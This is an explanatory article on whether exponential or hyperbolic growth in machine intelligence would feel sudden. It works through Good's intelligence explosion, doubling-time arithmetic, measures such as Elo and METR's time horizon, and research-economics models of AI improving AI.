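# Exponential and hyperbolic growth of machine intelligence, and how sudden each would look

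## Exponential growth, hyperbolic growth and doubling time

Machine intelligence is the capacity of computer systems to do intellectual work, such as proving theorems, writing programs or planning experiments. Since the middle of the twentieth century, mathematicians and computer scientists have argued that this capacity could one day grow very quickly, because designing machines is itself intellectual work that a capable enough machine could do. People on both sides usually describe the growth as exponential or faster than exponential, and many readers take either phrase to mean that the change will come suddenly. If machine intelligence does grow exponentially or faster, will the change be sudden for the people living through it?

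### Good's intelligence explosion

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the best-known form of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

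*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that Good's conclusion depends on a step he left implicit, which is that the process repeats, with each better machine designing a still better one. Good did not state how long a round takes or how much intelligence increases in each round. Suppose every machine designs a successor 10% better than itself on some agreed measure. Intelligence then doubles in a little over seven rounds, which takes about seven weeks at one round a week and about 730 years at one round a century. Good's premises hold equally well in both cases.

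The premises also don't guarantee that the gains stay the same size. If the first successor is 10% better, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, every machine is better than its designer. But none is ever more than about 21% better than the first machine, so "unquestionably" was too strong. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore uses the term recursive self-improvement (AI doing part or all of the research that produces more capable AI) for cases where intelligence explodes, where progress only speeds up by some multiple, and where the gains soon fizzle out.

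In the 1965 paper, Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but this prediction does not specify the pace of progress afterwards. Good (1962) came closer to giving a speed in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He expected "an explosive development in science" in which medicine and other fields would make "giant strides every month", and explained in a note that "explosive" meant far faster than had ever happened in any science. His guess for the date was 1978. However, he did not derive the monthly strides from the design argument, and he conceded that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he bet that it did not.

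Current definitions of an intelligence explosion still differ on whether it must be fast. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines a software-driven intelligence explosion as a feedback loop strong enough to accelerate AI progress even with no growth in computing power or in the number of human researchers. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of a 2026 paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues published by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes an explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. A self-sustaining loop that took decades to double anything would fit Tadepalli's definition but not GovAI's description. Two people can therefore agree that an "intelligence explosion" is likely but expect progress at very different speeds.

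### Growth rate and doubling time

The growth rate of a quantity is the proportion by which it increases per unit of time, such as 2% a year. Its doubling time is the time it takes to double at its current pace. Exponential growth is growth at a constant growth rate, so that the doubling time stays the same however large the quantity becomes. In symbols, a quantity that starts at A₀ and grows at a constant rate g follows

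A(t) = A₀e^(gt),

and it doubles when e^(gT) = 2, which gives a doubling time of T = ln 2/g, or about 0.693/g. With the growth rate in percent this becomes the rule of 70: divide 70 by the percentage. At 1% a year the doubling time is about 70 years, at 3% about 23 years, and at 10% about 7 years. The rule is a good approximation for small rates only. For a quantity that gains 60% each year it gives 14 months, while the true figure is nearly 18.

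Growth can be exponential even when g is small. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten gave the example of a savings account that pays 1% a year. Because the interest is 1% of the current balance, the balance grows exponentially, but it takes about 70 years to double. In his second post, Felten remarked that he would never experience a "wealth explosion" from the account.

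Felten's other example, computing power, also grows exponentially and differs from the account only in its much higher rate. Under Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the speed and capacity of computers double every 18 months, computing power doubled some 33 times in about fifty years, a roughly ten-billion-fold increase. Over the same period, the account grows by about 64%. Felten judged that even the growth in computing had not fundamentally changed human existence and that its effects on society had been gradual. That judgement is open to dispute and depends heavily on what one counts as the effect.

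### Growth faster than exponential

Super-exponential growth is growth whose rate keeps rising, so that doubling times shrink. It can be quite gradual. Suppose a quantity grows at 10% a year at first, and the growth rate itself rises by 1% a year, to 10.1% after one year and so on. The first doubling takes 6.7 years, the second 6.3 and the third 5.9. The growth remains super-exponential for as long as this pattern continues, but the quantity is finite at every date.

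Hyperbolic growth is super-exponential growth that follows a power law, and its formula reaches infinity at a finite date. In the simplest case, a quantity's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size, so the rate doubles when the quantity doubles. This is the p = 2 case of the family dA/dt = kA^p. If the quantity starts at 1 and initially grows at 10% a year, its size after t years is 1/(1 − 0.1t).

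The table compares that curve with two others. The exponential e^(0.1t) has the same starting value and initial growth rate. A second hyperbola, 1/(1 − 0.001t), starts out growing at 0.1% a year.

| Level reached | Exponential, 10% a year throughout | Hyperbola, 10% a year at the start | Hyperbola, 0.1% a year at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | year 6.9 | year 5 | year 500 |
| 4 | year 13.9 | year 7.5 | year 750 |
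| 8 | year 20.8 | year 8.75 | year 875 |
| 16 | year 27.7 | year 9.4 | year 937.5 |
| Infinity | never | year 10 | year 1,000 |

The exponential doubles every 6.9 years. The first hyperbola starts at the same growth rate, but its rate rises, so it doubles after 5 years, again after another 2.5 and again after another 1.25. These intervals keep halving and add up to 10 years, so the hyperbola doubles infinitely many times before year 10. The two curves are hard to tell apart at first. They stand at 1.105 and 1.111 after one year, and at 1.35 and 1.43 after three years, a gap that a noisy measurement could easily hide. At year 9 they stand at 2.5 and 10.

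Hyperbolic growth, shown in the last column, is the more dramatic form, but here it is barely noticeable for centuries. The first doubling takes 500 years, and a person who lived through the first 80 would see a total rise of about 9%. By year 900 the quantity has reached 10 and is still growing at only 1% a year, the same rate as Felten's savings account. An exponential that doubled every month would multiply by 4,096 in its first year.

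A hyperbola's growth rate changes along the curve. At year 990 the slow hyperbola has reached 100 and grows at 10% a year, and its last ten years repeat the fast curve exactly, at a hundred times the level. So growth can be hyperbolic but slow for many lifetimes and then become fast. Someone who claims that change will be sudden, or that it won't, has to give both the form of the growth and its rate at a stated date, because neither can be worked out from the other.

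Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* describes a model by Ray Solomonoff in which a fixed number of human computer scientists work alongside a growing population of machines. As this combined community grows, the doubling time of computing power per dollar shortens. The equation keeps the same form at every level of AI spending and always reaches infinity at a finite date, but the date depends on the spending. If computing power per dollar doubles every four years at first, the date falls about four and a half years after machines reach near-human ability at one level of spending, eleven years after at a tenth of that level, and twenty-one and a half years after at a hundredth.

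Slow super-exponential growth may also have happened already. Felten wrote in his first post that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows super-exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments that almost every measure of human output had done so over long periods. He gave round figures for population growth of 0.001% a year, then 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. By the rule of 70, those rates mean doubling times of about 70,000, 7,000, 700 and 70 years. If Christiano's figures are roughly right, the growth rate rose a thousandfold, and for nearly all of that time growth was too slow for anyone to notice in their lifetime.

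### Finite-time singularities and other singularities

A finite-time singularity is the date at which a growth formula reaches infinity. Felten knew of no theoretical basis for expecting machine intelligence to reach one. In his second post he went too far by ruling out all faster-than-exponential growth, since such growth can stay finite, as it does in the tame curve above, whose growth rate rises by 1% a year. Even a formula that becomes infinite can describe the years before it does. The economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, whom Sandberg discusses, rejected hyperbolic laws for the growth of knowledge, arguing that infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. Sandberg answered that a model can be useful if it fits present and near-future growth well, even if it fails later when factors outside the model take over. He compared this to gravity, where the equations of Newton and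 Einstein contain singularities that physicists read as limits of the theory. On this sensible reading, the year 10 in the table is the latest date by which something must have broken the pattern, rather than a forecast of infinite intelligence.

Outside mathematics, "singularity" has meant many things. In a 1958 tribute to John von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about how technological progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) recounts that the writer Vernor Vinge used the word in 1983 for a transition after which the world passes beyond human understanding. It also quotes Elon Musk, who said in 2025, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity", and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said the same year that the event horizon was already past and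 that "the takeoff has started". (Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it.) The event horizon metaphor suggests a point of no return, but neither remark gives a growth rate.

Sandberg's survey lists nine senses:

- accelerating change, meaning exponential or super-exponential growth of technology
- technology that speeds up the development of further technology
- Good's intelligence explosion
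- the emergence of superintelligence
- a horizon beyond which prediction fails
- a shift to a new form of organisation, such as humanity giving way to a successor
- a crisis that growing complexity brings on
- the inflexion point of an S-shaped curve, where growth stops accelerating and begins to slow
- infinite progress in a finite time, which few people if any find plausible

Some of these senses are close to opposites, since the inflexion point is the moment when acceleration ends. Sandberg adds that a singularity in most of these senses could be fast or slow on the timescale of computers, hardware development, human lives or history. He also complains that the word has led critics to assume an actual mathematical infinity and dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the singularity as the hypothesised end state, the intelligence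 explosion as the process that leads there, and recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, but few other authors keep to these definitions. From here on, "singularity" appears only in "finite-time singularity", the date at which a formula reaches infinity.

To judge a claim about sudden growth, one must first choose a measure, because computing power, test scores and economic output may grow at different rates. The next step is to work out the growth law from how AI contributes to its own improvement, then check it against data, first the long history of population and output, then recent measurements of AI systems. Once its parameters have numerical values, the law gives the time between one level of capability and another. One can then ask when people would notice the growth, and how much a society could get done before the next doubling.

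## Choosing a measure of machine intelligence

"Machine intelligence doubles every year" has no definite meaning unless we specify what is being measured. Even if all researchers agreed on a ranking of AI systems from least to most intelligent, it could show that this year's best system beats last year's, but not that it is twice as intelligent, because many different sets of numbers fit the same ranking. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this problem less recognised than the familiar one that researchers disagree about what to rank. Most tests count the tasks a system can do. The AI researcher François Chollet argues that intelligence is the ability to learn many skills efficiently, so a measure of it should divide capability by the data and computing used to produce the system. If a system passes twice as many tests after training on a hundred times as much data,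 it has improved by the number of tasks it can do but got worse by Chollet's measure.

### Linear or exponential progress in chess

Felten based his main argument against an intelligence explosion on computer chess. In his second post for Princeton CITP, he showed that the Elo ratings of chess programs had risen in a nearly straight line for over thirty years, while computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. Elo is the standard measure of playing skill, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score 64% of the points in their games. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found the same pattern in programs from 1957 to 2019. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points, and differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings.

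Felten then asked what would follow if designing machines were like playing chess. The intelligence of a machine would take the place of computing power, and its output as a designer would grow only with the logarithm of that intelligence:

dI/dt = k log I.

Under this law, intelligence at time T grows roughly as T log T, only slightly faster than linearly. When intelligence rises from 1,000 units to 1,000,000, the yearly gain in units only doubles, so the percentage growth rate falls by a factor of 500. Felten found it very plausible that machine design works this way, but he did not claim to know that it does.

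*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* replies that Elo is itself a logarithmic scale. It is based on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a strength and sets the odds of one player beating another equal to the ratio of their strengths. A lead of 400 Elo points means ten times the strength, and a lead of about 120 points means twice the strength. Felten put the historical gain at about 50 points a year, which is linear growth in Elo. The same gain is exponential growth in strength, at 33% a year with a doubling time of 2.4 years, and both descriptions predict the same odds for every game.

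Felten had already addressed this objection in CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). He called the exponentiated rating "ExpElo", granted that it was mathematically just as good as Elo, and pointed out that such rescaling can turn any linear trend into an exponential one, or the reverse. He still thought Elo the natural choice, because chess officials had adopted it long before the debate about AI and because the US Chess Federation sorts players into classes 200 points wide. These reasons show that Elo is convenient for sorting human players, but not that it is the right quantity to put into an equation for machines that design machines.

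On the strength scale, the 242 Elo points gained from ten times the computing power are about a factor of four, so strength follows a power law in computing power with an exponent of about 0.6. If machine design followed the same law, the equation would be dA/dt = kA^0.6, and intelligence would grow roughly as T^2.5. The same chess games therefore support T log T growth on the Elo scale and T^2.5 growth on the strength scale. Thompson and colleagues also fitted a power law with the Elo rating itself as the output, and got an exponent of only 0.05. That figure means little, because the zero of the Elo scale is a convention. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would change the exponent but not the predicted result of any game.

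Part of Felten's argument holds. T log T and T^2.5 both grow more slowly than an exponential, so the chess analogy gives no explosion on either scale. Diminishing returns also appear in units that people already cared about, such as degrees of error in a weather forecast. According to Thompson and colleagues, the computing power that the US weather service uses grew nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017. The average error of its three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 degrees in 2017, and each tenfold increase in computing power went with an improvement of a third of a degree. But a straight line on a chart doesn't show that progress is slow in general, because whether the line is straight depends on the choice of axis.

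### What a change of scale cannot alter

Taking the logarithm of a measure turns exponential growth into linear growth, and can turn super-exponential growth into exponential growth. A quantity that goes from 10 to 100 to 10,000 to 100,000,000 in successive years is growing super-exponentially, but its base-10 logarithm doubles each year, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8. Whether growth counts as super-exponential therefore depends on the measure.

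The date of a finite-time singularity depends less on the choice of measure. The fast hyperbola from the previous section, 1/(1 − 0.1t), reaches infinity in year 10. The number of times it has doubled is a logarithm of its size, so it rises much more slowly: 3.3 in year 9, 6.6 in year 9.9 and 10 in year 9.99. But this count also passes every finite number before year 10, because the logarithm of a quantity grows without limit whenever the quantity does. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls two measures "similar" when neither can grow without bound unless the other does, and shows that if one of two similar measures has a singularity, so does the other. The choice between Elo and ExpElo therefore doesn't affect whether there is a singularity.

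The agreement breaks down when one of the two scales has a maximum. Engineers often describe a machine by its mean time between failures. A system that does 90% of its tasks correctly fails once in 10 tasks on average, one at 99% fails once in 100, and one at 99.9% once in 1,000. At 100% it never fails, and the mean time between failures is infinite. Suppose a system starts with a 10% failure rate and improves by one percentage point a year. Its mean number of tasks between failures after t years is

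1/(0.10 − 0.01t) = 10/(1 − 0.1t).

This is the fast hyperbola multiplied by ten, so it also reaches infinity in year 10. But the underlying change is only a rise from 90% to 100% in ten equal steps, which few people would call an explosion.

Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for an infinity that comes from the way one measures and disappears under a better choice of coordinates. The 1916 description of a black hole contained one at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that nothing became infinite there.

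A maximum score can also make a real change look small. When a score rises from 99% to 99.9%, it moves by less than one point, but failures become ten times rarer. A hospital that runs a million tests would make 1,000 mistakes instead of 10,000.

No one can play chess better than perfectly, so chess has a ceiling on any scale, and both Elo and ExpElo must level off there. Felten considered a player who errs on 1% of moves, which is one error every two games on average if games last fifty moves. If half the games contain no error, the player draws those against a perfect opponent and takes at least 25% of the points overall, so perfect play is at most about 200 Elo points higher. The computer scientist Ken Regan estimated the rating of perfect play at about 3600, when the best programs were rated between 3400 and 3500. A chess master who commented on CITP questioned only the height of this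 ceiling. He doubted that programs were so close to it, because DeepMind's AlphaZero had just found a new and stronger style of play.

### What the time horizon measures

The most widely cited measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. It resembles a mean time between failures. The research organisation METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), using about 170 tasks, mostly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes the method as plotting a system's success rate against the logarithm of the time that people need for each task, fitting a falling S-shaped curve, and finding the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

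Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the shape of the curve. If a system is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, measured by how long a human would take, its success rate falls exponentially with the length of the task, and the 50% horizon is a half-life. A system that has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. On this model, a system doubles its horizon by halving its failure rate, which does not make it twice as intelligent in any obvious sense.

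*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes a related calculation with steps instead of minutes. If one failed step fails the whole task, and each step succeeds independently with probability s, the number of steps a system completes half the time is ln 0.5/ln s. That is about 7 steps at 90% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Task length can therefore grow exponentially while accuracy rises by ever smaller amounts. Here task length is often the better guide to usefulness, because an assistant that can complete 693 steps can do jobs that are too long for one that can complete only 69.

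The required success rate matters as much as the task length. If a system fails at a constant rate and has a 50% horizon of ten hours, its 80% horizon is a little over three hours, its 90% horizon is about an hour and a half, and its 99% horizon is under nine minutes. The 99% horizon would have to double about six times to reach ten hours. METR measured a somewhat larger gap at 80%, with horizons four to six times shorter than at 50%, and judged its data insufficient to estimate horizons at very high success rates such as 95%.

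Estimates at high success rates therefore depend on theory, which is unsettled. In 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis of a constant failure rate and concluded that failure becomes less likely as a task goes on. Zhao showed that the published curves cannot establish this either, because a mixture of constant failure rates can produce the same curve as a falling rate if some tasks are harder per minute than others. The shape of the curve still changes the estimates. For the ten-hour system, a constant failure rate gives a 99% horizon of about nine minutes, while a curve of the form METR fits, with a slope that Zhao uses as an illustration, gives about two.

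The human scale on the axis can also mislead. Ord notes that the people who attempted METR's tasks succeeded only about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a ten-hour horizon does not mean that a system matches a person only up to ten hours. If the horizon became infinite, the system would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the suite, but it might still be poor at learning on the job, learning from few examples or having original ideas, which the suite does not test. METR found that AI agents struggled in "messier" settings, where they got no clear feedback or had to search for information.

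### Five candidate measures

| Measure | What a doubling means | What it leaves out | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | Twice the useful computation, from more chips, better chips or better algorithms | Whether more computation helps with a given task | A bigger budget looks like a smarter machine |
| Time horizon | Tasks that take people twice as long, at the same success rate | Messy work and skills outside the task suite | It can go to infinity when errors merely reach zero |
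| Benchmark index | Nothing fixed, since only differences in points carry meaning | Abilities that nobody has turned into a test | A straight line looks slow whatever the consequences |
| Price of a fixed capability (halving) | The same work at half the cost | Anything that AI could not do before | Prices can plunge while the best systems stand still |
| World output | Twice the value of goods and services | Safety, power and whatever has no price | Large changes in one small sector barely show |

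Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates its growth from three factors. Each year, computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency about 3-fold. Together these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which the report rounds down to 10, a doubling about every 3.6 months. The report warns that each factor is uncertain and that the true rate could be much higher or lower. If algorithmic efficiency grows 6-fold a year, as one study it cites estimates, effective compute grows 22.5-fold a year and doubles every 2.7 months.

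If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it grows ten-billion-fold in a decade. Someone who can run one copy of an AI system today could then run ten billion, more than the number of people on Earth, but those copies would not necessarily be more intelligent. Genewein and colleagues say that capability might grow linearly, if each equal gain needs a constant multiple of effective compute, or exponentially, if capability rises in proportion to it, or anything in between. They add that AI's contribution to its own improvement could make growth faster than exponential. Results may also be uneven across fields because, according to Ord's paper, much recent progress comes from training on problems whose answers a program can check, and unlimited computing might not help where no such check exists. The 3.6-month doubling time of effective compute therefore measures the growth of an input and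 is a poor guide to how fast anything else will change.

Benchmark indices come closer to measuring ability. Single tests soon become too easy, so researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind devised a method, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), that uses overlapping results to place many tests and AI systems on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index is one such scale. Estimated capability on the paper's scale rose linearly over time. The method uses no information about dates or computing power, so the linear trend comes from the data. However, the scale's units are like those of Elo ratings, and if the scale is exponentiated, the same systems improve exponentially. A 10% rise in such an index is therefore no more meaningful than a 10% rise in a chess player's rating.

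One can also define intelligence so that it has a maximum. Genewein and colleagues use the Legg–Hutter score as a reference point. It is an agent's average performance across all computable tasks, with more weight on simpler ones. A theoretical agent called AIXI achieves the highest possible score, but no real computer can run it. On this scale, machine intelligence can approach that maximum but never reach infinity, however fast its computing power grows. The score is useful for reasoning about limits, but no one can use it to measure next year's systems.

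The price of a fixed capability has a clearer unit than any of these. Genewein and colleagues cite studies in which the price of reaching a fixed test score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, or 13 on average in another sample, so prices halved every three to five months. Some of the fall comes from competition between sellers. Even if prices fell by a factor of only 4 a year, work that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. This could transform many industries even if the best systems stopped improving. Falling prices matter less in fields that need the best systems, such as cyber-defence, where attackers can buy the cheaper systems too.

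World output, the total value of the goods and services that people produce, is the measure furthest from the machines and closest to ordinary life. The best argument for using it is Felten's remark that people do not value computing power for its own sake. Weather forecasting shows how much growth in computing power can differ from growth in its benefits. Computing power grew nearly a trillionfold while errors roughly halved, and Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that all weather forecasts together are worth $31.5 billion a year to the United States, well under 1% of its economy. But output would give poor warning of dangers from weapons or the loss of human control, since either could change a great deal before affecting the total.

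### Matching the measure to the consequence

Progress that is smooth on one measure can be abrupt on another. CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4* gives a simple model in which an AI system's error rate on a task falls exponentially while the human error rate stays fixed. As long as people make fewer mistakes than the system, they keep the job and the system adds no value. Once the system makes fewer mistakes than people, the value it adds climbs steeply, then flattens as its error rate approaches zero.

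Suppose people err 5% of the time, and a system starts at 40% and halves its error rate every year. If the system is useless until it beats people, nothing changes for three years. In the fourth year its error rate falls from 5% to 2.5%, which delivers half of all the improvement that will ever come, and by the end of the fifth year three quarters of it has arrived. Over a long timescale this looks like a step. Felten offered the model as a case where AI makes a difference without an explosion, though a commenter reasonably asked whether a sudden, permanent step across nearly all tasks should count as an explosion. How sudden the step is also depends on the halving time. If errors halved every twenty years, the wait would last sixty years and the step would take another forty. The model's assumption that a system is useless until it beats people also fails wherever a person and a machine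 catch each other's mistakes.

A practical rule is to use the measure closest to the consequence of interest. For the effect on office jobs, that might be the price of completing a given task as reliably as an employer requires. For the danger of automated hacking, it might be the rate at which AI systems break into well-defended networks. Effective compute suits questions about how many AI workers a company could run.

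A second measure on a different kind of scale is also useful, preferably one with a maximum if the first has none. For example, "Mean time between failures doubled this year, as the error rate fell from 2% to 1%" shows both how much less often someone has to step in and how little room for improvement remains.

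## Working out the growth law from AI that improves AI

When AI does part of the research that produces better AI, the speed of progress depends on the level that AI has already reached. The simplest equation for such a loop is

dA/dt = kA^p,

where A is the chosen measure of machine intelligence, k is a constant and p is the growth exponent. Whenever A doubles, the yearly gain multiplies by 2^p and the percentage growth rate multiplies by 2^(p − 1).

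### Solutions for different growth exponents

Dividing both sides by A^p and integrating gives A as a function of time. Let A₀ be the starting level and g the initial growth rate.

- For p = 1, growth is exponential, with A(t) = A₀e^(gt).
- For p below 1, A(t) = A₀[1 + (1 − p)gt]^(1/(1 − p)). In the long run A grows as a power of time, such as t² when p = 0.5, and each doubling takes longer than the one before.
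- For p above 1, A(t) = A₀/[1 − (p − 1)gt]^(1/(p − 1)). This is hyperbolic growth, with a finite-time singularity at t = 1/((p − 1)g).

The table shows how long four such curves take if the first doubling lasts one year in each case.

| | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 15% longer | the same | 13% shorter | half as long |
| Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | 20 years | 10 years | 5.8 years | just under 2 years |
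| Twenty doublings (about a millionfold) | 101 years | 20 years | 7.2 years | just under 2 years |
| Infinity | never | never | year 7.7 | year 2 |

All these times scale with the length of the first doubling. If the first doubling took a century, the p = 1.2 curve would take 580 years to rise a thousandfold and would reach infinity after about 770. If the first doubling took a week, even the p = 0.8 curve, which is slower than exponential, would rise a thousandfold in under five months and a millionfold in under two years.

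*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* retells a p = 2 case that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. Suppose AI researchers work on speeding up the computers they run on, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. After each doubling the researchers think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so the formula gives infinite speed after four years.

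### Deriving the exponent from research economics

Solomonoff's case assumes that researchers who think twice as fast always make progress twice as fast. In practice, people who work on the same problems at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and they tend to find the easy ideas first. The economist Charles Jones put both effects into one equation in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1 − β).

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ is 1 if researchers never duplicate each other's work and lower if they do. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Any β above zero makes the exponent on A less than 1, so with a fixed number of researchers, the percentage growth rate of A keeps falling.

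Now let AI supply all the researchers. If A is the efficiency of the AI software and C is the computing power set aside for research, a company can run L = CA AI researchers. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λA^(1 + λ − β).

If C is fixed, everything in front of A is a constant, and the growth exponent is p = 1 + λ − β.

For example, if λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 52%. If β = 0.4, doubling A also makes ideas harder to find, which cuts the growth rate by 24%. Together the two effects raise the growth rate by 15%, so p = 1.2 and growth is hyperbolic. If β = 0.8, the cut is 43%, so the growth rate falls by 13% with every doubling of A, and p = 0.8.

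A loop with p = 0.8 can still begin with a burst of progress. Suppose human researchers double A every year, and a company then adds AI researchers equal to ten times its human staff. With λ = 0.6, progress immediately becomes about four times as fast. It then slows, returning to the human pace after ten more doublings of A. Those doublings raise A a thousandfold in about five and a half years, compared with ten years at the old rate. People living through this might well call the start sudden, even though the growth is slower than exponential.

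Research papers often also report the returns to research, r, which is how many times output doubles when research input doubles once. In Jones's equation the growth rate stays constant when A^β rises in step with L^λ, so r = λ/β. The two cases above have r = 1.5 and r = 0.75. It is easy to confuse r with p because both pass 1 when λ = β. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses r for the exponent p, while Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use it for the returns to research in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

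The difference matters for speed because p = 1 + β(r − 1). If λ = 0.15 and β = 0.1, r is again 1.5, but p is only 1.05. With a first doubling of one year, that curve reaches infinity after 29 years, while the curve with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 does so after 7.7 years. The loop accelerates whenever r is above 1, but how quickly it does so also depends on β.

The derivation treats better AI as simply more workers. Ord therefore calls the result a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion, and regards it as a lower bound, since AI researchers could also make their successors cleverer. Tadepalli objects that the same assumption overstates what more workers can do. It implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, a leading researcher, which Tadepalli finds implausible. His own model separates capability, the share of research tasks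 that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research that a given amount of computing yields on those tasks. In this model, a company can increase efficiency a thousandfold and still be held back by tasks that only people can do.

### Estimates of the feedback loop

Dividing the growth rate of research output by the growth rate of research input gives an estimate of r. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses this method as part of a test of whether today's loop sustains itself, meaning that AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. The test multiplies three quantities, and the loop sustains itself if the product exceeds 1.

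The first is r. Cunningham and colleagues use estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year, which means algorithmic efficiency triples. They treat research input as also tripling, because the staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. This gives r = 1.

The second is the effect of efficiency on capability, measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points, assuming that better algorithms help as much as extra training compute.

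The third is the effect of capability on research, for which they have almost no direct evidence. They calculate that each additional point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15% for the loop to sustain itself. For a rough comparison, they spread the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported from using Claude over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives 9% a point. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would at least halve the estimate.

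With the 9% figure, a doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, which raises research effort by a little under 50%. With r = 1, that extra effort eventually produces about 0.56 of another doubling. The next round adds 0.56 of that amount, or 0.31 of a doubling, and so on. Including the first doubling, the rounds add up to about 2.3 doublings, so the loop amplifies progress from outside but cannot keep accelerating on its own.

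This conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list estimates of algorithmic progress of 1.5-fold a year at small scale, 2.5-fold at the largest scale and 10-fold for all stages of training together. If research input still triples, r would be 0.4, 0.8 and 2.1, giving loop strengths of about 0.2, 0.5 and 1.2, the last of which is above the threshold. Errors in the productivity figure would change all three loop strengths. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the effect of capability on research to rise, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. The 2026 data therefore favour a loop that is not yet self-sustaining, but they are too rough to rule out a self-sustaining one.

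Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) report a more dramatic result in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their simulation, a singularity arrives within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors. The economist Basil Halperin is an author of both this paper and the one by Cunningham and colleagues. The two are compatible because Cunningham and colleagues measure a loop in which people still do much of the work, while the simulation assumes people no longer do any software research.

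Davidson and colleagues also study what happens when progress in one field of research speeds up progress in another. Suppose progress in AI software is proportional to A^0.6 B^0.5, where A is the level of the software and B is the efficiency of chips, and progress in chips is proportional to A^0.5 B^0.6. If only one field advances, its exponent is 0.6 and its percentage growth rate falls. If A and B rise in step, each field has an exponent of 1.1 and both grow hyperbolically. Revenue can add another feedback loop, since better AI earns money that pays for more chips and research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds a similar effect between organisations that share improvements. The whole industry can have a self-amplifying loop even if no single company does.

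Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance that a feedback loop would sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These are judgements about whether progress would accelerate, not how fast it would go. The loops with better odds are also likely to be slower, because a new generation of software takes months, while new chip-making machines and factories take years. Acceleration may therefore be most likely where people would have the most warning.

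### Compute as a bottleneck

The formula p = 1 + λ − β assumes that more AI researchers can keep making progress on a fixed stock of chips. But AI researchers need computing power to run experiments. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent only 10% of its research compute in 2024 on final training runs and 90% on experiments and other trial work. If a project's time is split equally between experiments and thinking and coding, infinitely fast researchers would only double its speed.

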